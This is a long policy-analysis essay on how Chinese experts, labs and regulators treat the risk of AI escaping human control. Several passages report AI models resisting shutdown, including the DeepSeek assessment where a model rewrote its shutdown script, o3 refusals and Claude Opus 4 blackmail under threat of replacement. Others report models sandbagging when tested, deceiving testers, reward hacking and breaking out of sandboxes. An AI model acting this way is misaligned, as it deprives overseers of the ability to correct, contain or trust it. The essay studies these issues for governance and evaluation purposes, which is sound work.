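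His forecasts have hardly changed. In 2024 he still expected machines to match everything people can do in about 20 years, and asked, "what will be left for us to do?" He also remains hopeful, describing AGI as a future "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation that will spread into space while people watch over the Earth.

### Those who doubt it or expect a long wait

Huang shows that someone can expect AGI to be far off and still worry seriously about it. Zhang Bo, who criticizes existing neural networks and has long thought AGI is far off, has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". He differs from Yao mainly in how soon he thinks the rules will be needed.

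A stronger objection is that today's methods won't lead to general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California to direct the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long compared systems that learn from huge amounts of data to parrots, which repeat what they hear. He contrasts them with crows, which can work out for themselves how to use passing cars to crack nuts. If he is right, making these systems larger won't produce the agent that Bostrom describes, and it is too early to spend money on controlling one. Recent models have made the comparison harder to defend. It also doesn't fully answer the worry, because a system could be dangerous without understanding the world as a crow does.

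The state think tank CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. Ranking by near-term likelihood is sensible for problems that people can solve quickly once they appear, but it works less well for a problem that may need decades of research, because that research has to start while the danger is still unlikely.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Their leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Bostrom argues that self-improvement turns AGI into superintelligence, so anyone who expects AI to stop at the human level needs a reason. A shortage of chips or slow real-world experiments could hold it there, at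 least for a while.

An engineer may also worry more about jobs and concentrated power than about AI escaping human control. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expected AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down. His worst case was a society in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent it. He proposed giving everyone cheap, open access to the most advanced models. That would spread the benefits and the power but make a dangerous model impossible to recall.

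### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen turned to AI safety later than Huang, after more than a decade at IBM and a period in charge of AI at the online retailer JD.com. He is known more for the organisations he runs than for signing statements. His Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in 2026 he became chair of the new AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, a police research institute, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks and a state centre for evaluating information security, so the group will have a lot to discuss besides frontier risk.

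Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, the line rises at 45 degrees if both advance equally. A flatter line means that developers are improving models' capabilities faster than their safety, which Zhou thinks has been happening.

As a slogan this is clear and useful. As a law it has problems:

- The two axes have no common unit. A researcher could turn almost any line into a 45-degree one by changing the scale.
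- Equal progress would preserve an existing gap. If safety starts well behind capability, it has to advance faster to catch up.
- The amount of safety people need may not rise steadily. A model that can't copy itself needs no defence against copying, and one that can may suddenly need a very good one.

The idea may not be entirely original either. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Zhou introduced it soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities and protective measures. METR's version is easier to apply because it compares the protection in place with what a particular capability requires.

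The laboratory has made the law more concrete in its own risk tests, which cover seven areas, including self-replication, deception and AI research that runs out of control. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that safeguards should be tightened, while crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests. Fixed lines avoid the problem of units, but the results depend on where the laboratory draws them.

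The paper that sets out the law also has a roadmap for safe AGI, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". It is modeled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: noticing associations, predicting the effects of an action, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. On the lowest rung of Zhou's ladder, ordinary training makes a model approximately aligned. On the middle rung, people can intervene in its workings. At the top, the model reflects on its own conduct and keeps improving its understanding of human values.

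*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds some of the roadmap's sorting odd. Machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour, is on the bottom rung and learning from human feedback is on the middle one, although both often use the same kind of further training. Some entries, such as "scalable oversight" (supervising systems too capable for people to check directly), are names for unsolved problems. The ladder is a reasonable list of research topics but not a plan, because it doesn't explain how to get from one rung to the next with a machine as capable as its makers.

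### How SafeWork-R1 works

Zhou wants to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", so that developers build safety in from the beginning. His main example is a model called SafeWork-R1. The laboratory trained it in two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked examples that reason step by step before answering.
2. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tried many answers, an automatic checker scored them, and training made the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

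The method works well for mathematics because a program can check the result. Safety has no set of correct answers to check against, so a judge trained to recognise good and bad behaviour has to do the checking. The model may then learn to behave in ways that the judge rates highly but that aren't always good.

The laboratory reported that SafeWork-R1 scored about 46% better on average than its starting model on safety tests, without losing general ability. This is decent evidence for one part of Zhou's case, that developers don't always have to trade capability for safety, but weaker evidence that the laboratory has found a new way to build AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that research on safety by design usually looks for different architectures or mathematical guarantees, while SafeWork-R1 followed roughly the same steps as other leading models. The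 laboratory also started with a finished Alibaba model and added safety afterwards, the approach Zhou wanted to get away from. Most of the other research under the SafeWork name concerns less dramatic problems, such as false statements, faulty code and wasted computing power.

### How much research is there?

Concordia AI, the main source on the size of the field, published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI had counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key research groups.

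Output of safety papers has nearly quadrupled in two years. The growth is probably real, but single months are an unreliable measure of it because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. Papers on every kind of AI have multiplied too, so the count doesn't show that safety is getting a larger share of researchers' attention.

The subjects of the research have also changed. In 2024 Concordia AI found strong work on robustness against tricks and unusual inputs, and much less on interpreting what happens inside large models. Safety tests were starting to cover power-seeking and assistance with chemical or biological weapons, in addition to bias and forbidden content. Later papers are more often about agents, which act on a computer instead of just answering questions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers work on agents that copy themselves and on safer models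 for designing proteins, and its *AI Safety in China #25* reports research on agents that deceive people and on weaknesses in how agents use tools. Some of the 2026 papers in its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* study agents that disguise their misaligned actions.

Most of the research groups are at universities. Singer and colleagues mention SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions covering weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and a comprehensive survey of alignment methods. According to EconoTimes, nobody has published figures on how much money reaches independent researchers. This matters because a group that depends on a state university or a model developer may find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

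The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, matters more as a meeting place than as a producer of safety research. It has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But it is on an American trade blacklist, which could make it awkward for others to work with.

Company teams are the hardest to judge because they choose what to publish. Headlines from autumn 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking (when a model gets a high score by cheating), a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do in cyberattacks. Western companies face all of these problems too.

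### Measuring loss of control

Concordia AI also runs China's first independent platform for monitoring frontier risks. An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 developers in China and abroad. The platform runs standard tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It combines measures of a model's capability and safety into a risk index, so a very capable model with good safeguards can score lower than a weaker one without them.

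In late 2025, the highest loss-of-control index reached by any model was 50% higher than a year earlier, a larger rise than in the other three areas. But this record can't fall, so it isn't evidence about the typical model. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low indices in all four areas.

The 2026 results were more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, though some of the increase may come from changes in the tests, since it had launched a new version of the platform in July. The May finding is easier to explain. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about explosives, and customers and regulators notice when it fails, but few customers check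 whether a model would let them switch it off.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods. But it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. DeepSeek paid for the study, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings.

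Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. But Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. It might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought its actions had no real consequences. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, partly because the testers could see only the model's answers, not its inner workings.

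The guardrails matter because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave the guardrails out. The 40% figure is therefore at least as relevant as the 12% one. When testers attacked the model's safeguards and adapted as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Its dangerous abilities were still below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas studied, and it was much safer than its predecessor.

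### The association

In 2023 Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and some of China's leading AI experts wanted a Chinese one. At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Groups then began to compete for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", also in June 2024, and later led a municipal institute in Beijing.

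The contest ended without a winner in February 2025, when most of the main institutions joined the newly launched China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues think this suited the government, because it got a representative abroad without having to choose between the groups or place new demands on companies.

The association has no single well-known head. Its public champion is Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, although its website doesn't mention her. Yao, Xue and Zeng were the other main figures in building it, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At the launch, Fu disagreed about open models with Bengio, who has warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that criminals may find open models easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can also find their faults more easily. The DeepSeek test gives some support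 to both views, since anyone can examine the model or remove its guardrails.

Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people, while the association still had no staff or budget of its own in June 2025. It also had no role in testing models, though several of its members do that separately. Fu said it had government support, but outsiders did not know which ministry had given it. One surprising member was a research centre under the industry ministry that mostly promotes industry and does little work on AI. It may have been included to represent development among so many safety specialists.

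The association did become more visible at home. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. However, hosting a session takes little commitment, and the association would have more influence over developers if it could require them to submit models before release, as regulators do with new medicines.

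### What seventeen companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks that say how much risk is too much and what they will do when a model reaches that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body guided by the industry ministry, issued a domestic version. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed it and promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find serious dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do.

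The signatories have done least to keep their promise to be more open. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the companies had published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release. The figures are a little unfair to the signatories because they include models released before the promises and leave out any private testing, though private testing doesn't keep a promise to be more open.

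Alibaba and DeepSeek also didn't answer a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, didn't answer either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. The best Western companies disclose much more than the Chinese ones, but no company has a convincing plan for controlling a superintelligence.

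DeepSeek's decision to pay for Concordia AI's assessment is the clearest sign of a signatory doing more. The company let an embarrassing result about shutdown be published, which a firm interested only in its image would have avoided. But if the "0813" in the model's name is its date, the results came more than three months late for anyone deciding whether to use it. One thorough test is also only a start, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

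In February 2026, 13 companies signed a new set of promises on the safety of AI agents. Zhipu and MiniMax have gone public, and their listing documents are another way to check their safety claims, because a company can be penalized for misleading investors.

### Whose problems are they?

Much of the research agenda came from the West. The shutdown tests, reward hacking and scalable oversight all began in American and British research, as did "superalignment", the attempt to align AI far more capable than people. Chinese researchers have added their own tests and results but have seldom changed the research questions.

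Domestic priorities are easier to see in the work that officials sponsor. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes state-led tests for problems such as data leaks and false statements. CAICT invites companies to register for its own tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. New rules ban companies from offering children a virtual partner or family member. Parents in any country might want that rule, but keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers is a peculiarly Chinese priority.

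The two agendas overlap most in research on robustness. A method that stops users from tricking a model into explaining how to make a pathogen will also stop them from tricking it into discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. The large number of Chinese papers on such tricks is therefore weak evidence of what worries their authors or funders. Papers on whether an agent will hide its actions or resist shutdown are better evidence of concern about control, because a researcher who only wanted to satisfy the censors would have no reason to write them.

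## How far has the concern entered official documents?

Papers on shutdown resistance show what some Chinese researchers worry about, but they don't commit the state to anything. Official documents might do so, depending on who issued them and whether they are binding. Between 2021 and 2026, the official wording moved from a general principle of human control to descriptions of models that disable their own shutdown scripts. But the most detailed warnings appear in guidance, while the binding rules mainly cover content and other present harms.

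### "Always under human control"

According to Sheehan, the first hint of the concern in policy came in September 2021, when Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry published its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In the Chinese text, this follows a statement that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction, or stop a system at any time. A superintelligence might take away the last of these freedoms, but the list as a whole reads more like consumer protection than preparation for a machine that resists human control. The norms were not legally binding, came from a single ministry, and didn't necessarily reflect the party leadership's views.

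The internet regulator's first two AI regulations, binding rules from that period on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations". These were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights, not to find out whether anyone could control the system.

Xi Jinping raised the principle's status in October 2023 by including nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative is a short, non-binding statement of China's position on international governance, and it doesn't explain what might end human control. It matters mostly because it carries Xi's name, so officials can cite it. The standards committee TC260, for example, presents its later safety frameworks as carrying out the initiative.

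A few weeks later China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. China's representative was Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. The declaration is more explicit about the danger, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, but it placed no new requirements on the signatories. Many governments had to agree on its wording, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than a text that Chinese officials wrote for themselves.

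### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

Chinese officials wrote the next text themselves. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to set out a blueprint for economic and social policy. The decision it adopted has one clause on AI safety. The official English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which Sheehan translates more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

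The official English translation is vaguer than the Chinese about what the state will do and more definite about why. *Jianguan* (监管) is the ordinary Chinese word for what a regulator does to banks or food factories, whereas "oversight" in English can mean little more than keeping watch. The translation also presents safety as a result that the systems must ensure, while in the Chinese, *anquan* (safety) only describes the subject of the regulation.

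The clause appears in a section on national security risks, under the heading of public security governance. That part of the decision also deals with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. Sheehan concludes that the party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He is confident that the clause isn't about AI-generated content, because a separate section covers that.

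This is a reasonable inference about the size of the harm, but it is less informative about the cause. Regulators handle unsafe food by inspecting producers and recalling products, and they handle epidemics by detecting outbreaks early. A call to strengthen cybersecurity, where the problem is a human attacker, comes immediately before the AI clause. Any of these could be the model for AI, and none involves a system that tries to avoid correction.

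Later official commentary didn't settle the matter. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the dangers associated with frontier AI. An opinion piece in *People's Daily* came closer by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. The decision commits party and state bodies to build a regulatory system but places no requirements on companies.

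### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260 has since published the most detailed official account of AI's dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in three annual versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", but Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260, which drafted it with research institutes and companies. This matters because a committee's guidance has less force than a government order. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told state television that the framework is a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, not a mandatory law, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

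The table gives examples of what each version covers.

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | The same scenario might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Some models have reportedly refused shutdown, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests |
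| Open models | No developed discussion | Flaws spread to models built on an open one, and criminals can train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove the safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Misuse | AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain | Terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | People can launch complex cyberattacks with instructions in plain language |

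In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 said it could not rule out a future loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Most of the scenario in that version matches Bostrom's instrumental convergence, with self-awareness added. The "leap" described in version 2.0 is close to his intelligence explosion. Version 2.0 also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle refers to threats to human survival and development.

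TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of the danger as already present. The faults it lists in existing models include breaking rules to finish a task, taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. In some cases a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. The preface adds that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

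The countermeasures are less convincing than the warnings. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that version 2.0 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These controls are useful only if the system can't disable them, and version 3.0 describes models that have disabled a shutdown script. For open models, version 2.0 proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. Version 3.0 states the problem more clearly, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their safeguards. That criticism is fair, but it is also convenient for China, whose companies publish many open models.

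On misuse, version 2.0 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons of mass destruction. "Loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, not that a machine escapes. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data, which is practical for new models but can't help with those already released.

The frameworks use *anquan* as broadly as it is used elsewhere. In version 3.0, the "inherent" risks of AI include both a model that refuses to shut down and "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, which is a complaint about the United States. Both are *anquan* problems, but solving one need not bring any progress on the other.

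The statement of principles contains the same mixture. In a single sentence, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and asks for active study of shared norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). It asks only for study and doesn't propose any particular limit. Still, it included catastrophe in the document's governing principles when it could have kept to safer subjects.

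TC260 warned in version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, that AI might escape human control. On the same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman criticised "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's essay, which had given a similar warning. Since both bodies are part of the Chinese state, the timing fits the view that the ministry was rejecting Amodei's proposals for China more than his account of the danger.

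### What the leaders have said

Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior officials in China, gave an early high-level warning at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* put it first among that quarter's developments. The "gray rhino" he warned of was reckless competition between countries, so his concern was how people might develop AI rather than the goals a machine might have. He was also speaking to foreigners when China had good reason to present itself as the responsible power.

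That April, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Framework 3.0 lists the same three systems under its principle on preventing loss of control.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for what Concordia AI described as the first time. According to The Straits Times, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its "intrinsic and derivative risks". Both adjectives seem to come from the frameworks' classification, which suggests that the experts' vocabulary has reached his speechwriters. TC260 lists AI's escape from human control as a derivative risk, along with effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, so Xi's sentence covers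 catastrophe without singling it out.

Other officials use similar language about different dangers. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to keep control of weapon systems, a concern about who decides to fire. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it was also apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses.

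CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the official attitude as a belief that AI is powerful but governable. This helps explain how Xi can demand permanent human control and rapid development in the same speech. The belief would be wrong only if AI developed at the speed he wants could not be kept under control, a possibility official statements rarely consider.

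### Why loss of control ranks medium-to-low

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has been more willing to set priorities. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety that names two "frontier risks", "alignment resistance" and the possibility that AI might develop self-awareness. For the second, the report cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because two programs can exchange an efficient code without being self-aware.

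CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is:

- High priority goes to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority. They are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is relatively small.
- Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI get medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.
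- Low priority could go to applications that are still experimental or to threats with limited reach.

CAICT adds that loss of control, despite its medium-to-low ranking, calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The method can help a regulator with limited staff decide what to inspect this year.

It is less suitable for a catastrophe, because likelihood and maturity largely measure the same thing here. AGI is unlikely to escape soon mainly because nobody has built it, so counting both lowers the estimated risk twice for the same reason. The likelihood estimate is also shaky. In a separate report two months later, CAICT acknowledged that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. The chance that a future AGI escapes control can hardly be easier to estimate.

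The January report also weakens the case for calling the technology immature. It cites American experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario where it faced replacement. These were artificial tests of models far short of AGI, so they don't show that loss of control is close. But by CAICT's own method, a risk should rise in the ranking as its early forms appear in existing systems. If CAICT repeats the ranking, the result will help show whether the evidence from 2026 has changed views there.

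CAICT's testing has followed its priorities. Along with the ranking, it published results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

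### What the rules require

The government announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. In the meantime, lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI considers the clause mainly a signal of AI's importance, because it creates no new obligations for developers.

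China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, deal with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents identifying 11 threats. Concordia AI found that most were near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though some of the report's measures, such as limits on an agent's autonomy, suggest concern about human control.

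The closest thing to a rule on loss of control is a set of guidelines on agents that the internet regulator issued with other bodies in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. The term probably covers an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its operator, but the same defences would help with both.

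Some Chinese experts want to go much further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. Zhou cites scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and wants strict conditions on the State Council's power so that it isn't abused. He also led the drafting of one of two model AI laws by legal scholars, but admits that legal scholars disagree on whether China needs a comprehensive law now.

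In a November 2025 report co-led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference also proposed international emergency procedures that could halt dangerous experiments and the use of a model. The internet regulator organises the conference, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. Experts close to the regulator can evidently raise the subject without the leadership taking it up.

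### Is the concern shaping policy?

There are good reasons to think it is. The official warnings have become more specific each year, and the passages on shutdown scripts and deceptive models are hard to explain as censorship, because a model can resist shutdown without producing any forbidden text. The frameworks have also led to further work. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI's risks.

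A more sceptical reading is that the phrases mainly serve political control. The party wants to control information, companies and technology in any case, and "safe, reliable and controllable" suits all of these aims. Sheehan and Singer note that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. But the party can want political control and also fear runaway AI. Because it tolerates no rival centre of power, it has an unusually strong reason to fear a machine that nobody can command, and Sheehan and Singer count escape from human, "and therefore the party's", control among its fears.

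The warnings could also be there to impress foreign audiences. All three versions came with an English translation, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) records that the first was partly meant to promote consensus among governments and international organisations. Version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Sheehan and Singer still think version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers. TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative. Version 3.0 also appeared at Cybersecurity Week.

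Rivalry between Chinese agencies may also be part of the explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the internet regulator uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. That would give it a reason to list every serious risk, including ones it doesn't intend to act on, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how seriously the regulator takes it.

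Any of these motives could produce more such wording in official documents, so it won't settle the question. Actions that require a sacrifice and serve only one of the motives would be better evidence.

The clearest sign of official concern would be a binding requirement to test powerful models for self-copying, deception and resistance to shutdown before release, and to block the release of models that fail. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but don't require them to. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework envisages self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, acknowledged that routine professional testing is still missing in some areas, naming contaminated training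 data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. None of these is specifically a test for loss of control, though testing safeguards could include one.

A dedicated and growing budget would be stronger evidence of official concern than a framework, because it would be harder to explain as diplomacy, especially if officials didn't advertise it abroad. The state already pays for some relevant work through the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But no published budget shows how much public money goes to controlling advanced AI, and the national safety association had no budget of its own in mid-2025.

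Openness about failures would help to distinguish safety from political control. A regulator that wants to prevent accidents has reason to publish them so that other developers can learn, while one that mainly wants to protect the state's image would rather keep them quiet. The tests that showed in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, were run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The box on uncontrolled behaviour in version 3.0 refers only to "individual models" and names none. It would be a substantial change if Chinese regulators began publishing reports of failures in named Chinese models.

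On this evidence, the concern has shaped what Chinese experts draft and what leaders are willing to repeat, but it has so far done little to change what companies must do. This is partly because of the development-first argument and partly because regulators can't enforce limits without reliable tests. The standard on grading risks may be the first real trial of whether the concern can affect regulation. If the final version puts resistance to shutdown in a high grade, and a regulator then holds back a popular and politically harmless model because of it, the decision would be hard to explain as censorship or diplomacy.

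## What does this reception mean for cooperation on alignment?

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without permission or deceive the people who regulate it. China still has no binding rule to that effect. The Chinese and American governments took until September 2026 to agree even on a channel for telling each other about AI accidents. The scientists moved faster partly because their statement was not binding.

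### What the scientists agreed

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series that Andrew Yao helps convene. Wasil and Durgin list Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang (then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence), Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the main signatories.

At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants had already called for red lines. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, "including all copies". They would also have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their most advanced models would stay within the lines. The Beijing statement set out where the lines should be:

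- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

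The list combines Bostrom's concerns with fears of misuse. Someone who doubts that machines will ever escape control can still support the line on weapons, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid systems from having these abilities, even if they never use them. Developers can test for an ability before release, but these lines may conflict with ordinary progress, because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into computers. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 either came close to the line on cyberattacks or crossed it, depending on how one measures the damage, and nobody had the job of deciding which.

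Later meetings dealt more with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, participants proposed agreements between states on preparing for AI emergencies, and independent research into how to check that others comply. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for developers to show that their systems are safe.

It is hard to show that the dialogues changed policy. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies meeting in Seoul promised to define how much risk was too much, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory later set its own red lines. But in February 2024, before the Beijing meeting, the standards committee TC260 had warned companies about models that deceive people or copy themselves, so these concerns were already circulating among Chinese officials. The dialogues may have done more to bring people together. Yao and Xue Lan, who both took part, were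 among the founders of China's safety association a year later.

### Three summits, two vocabularies

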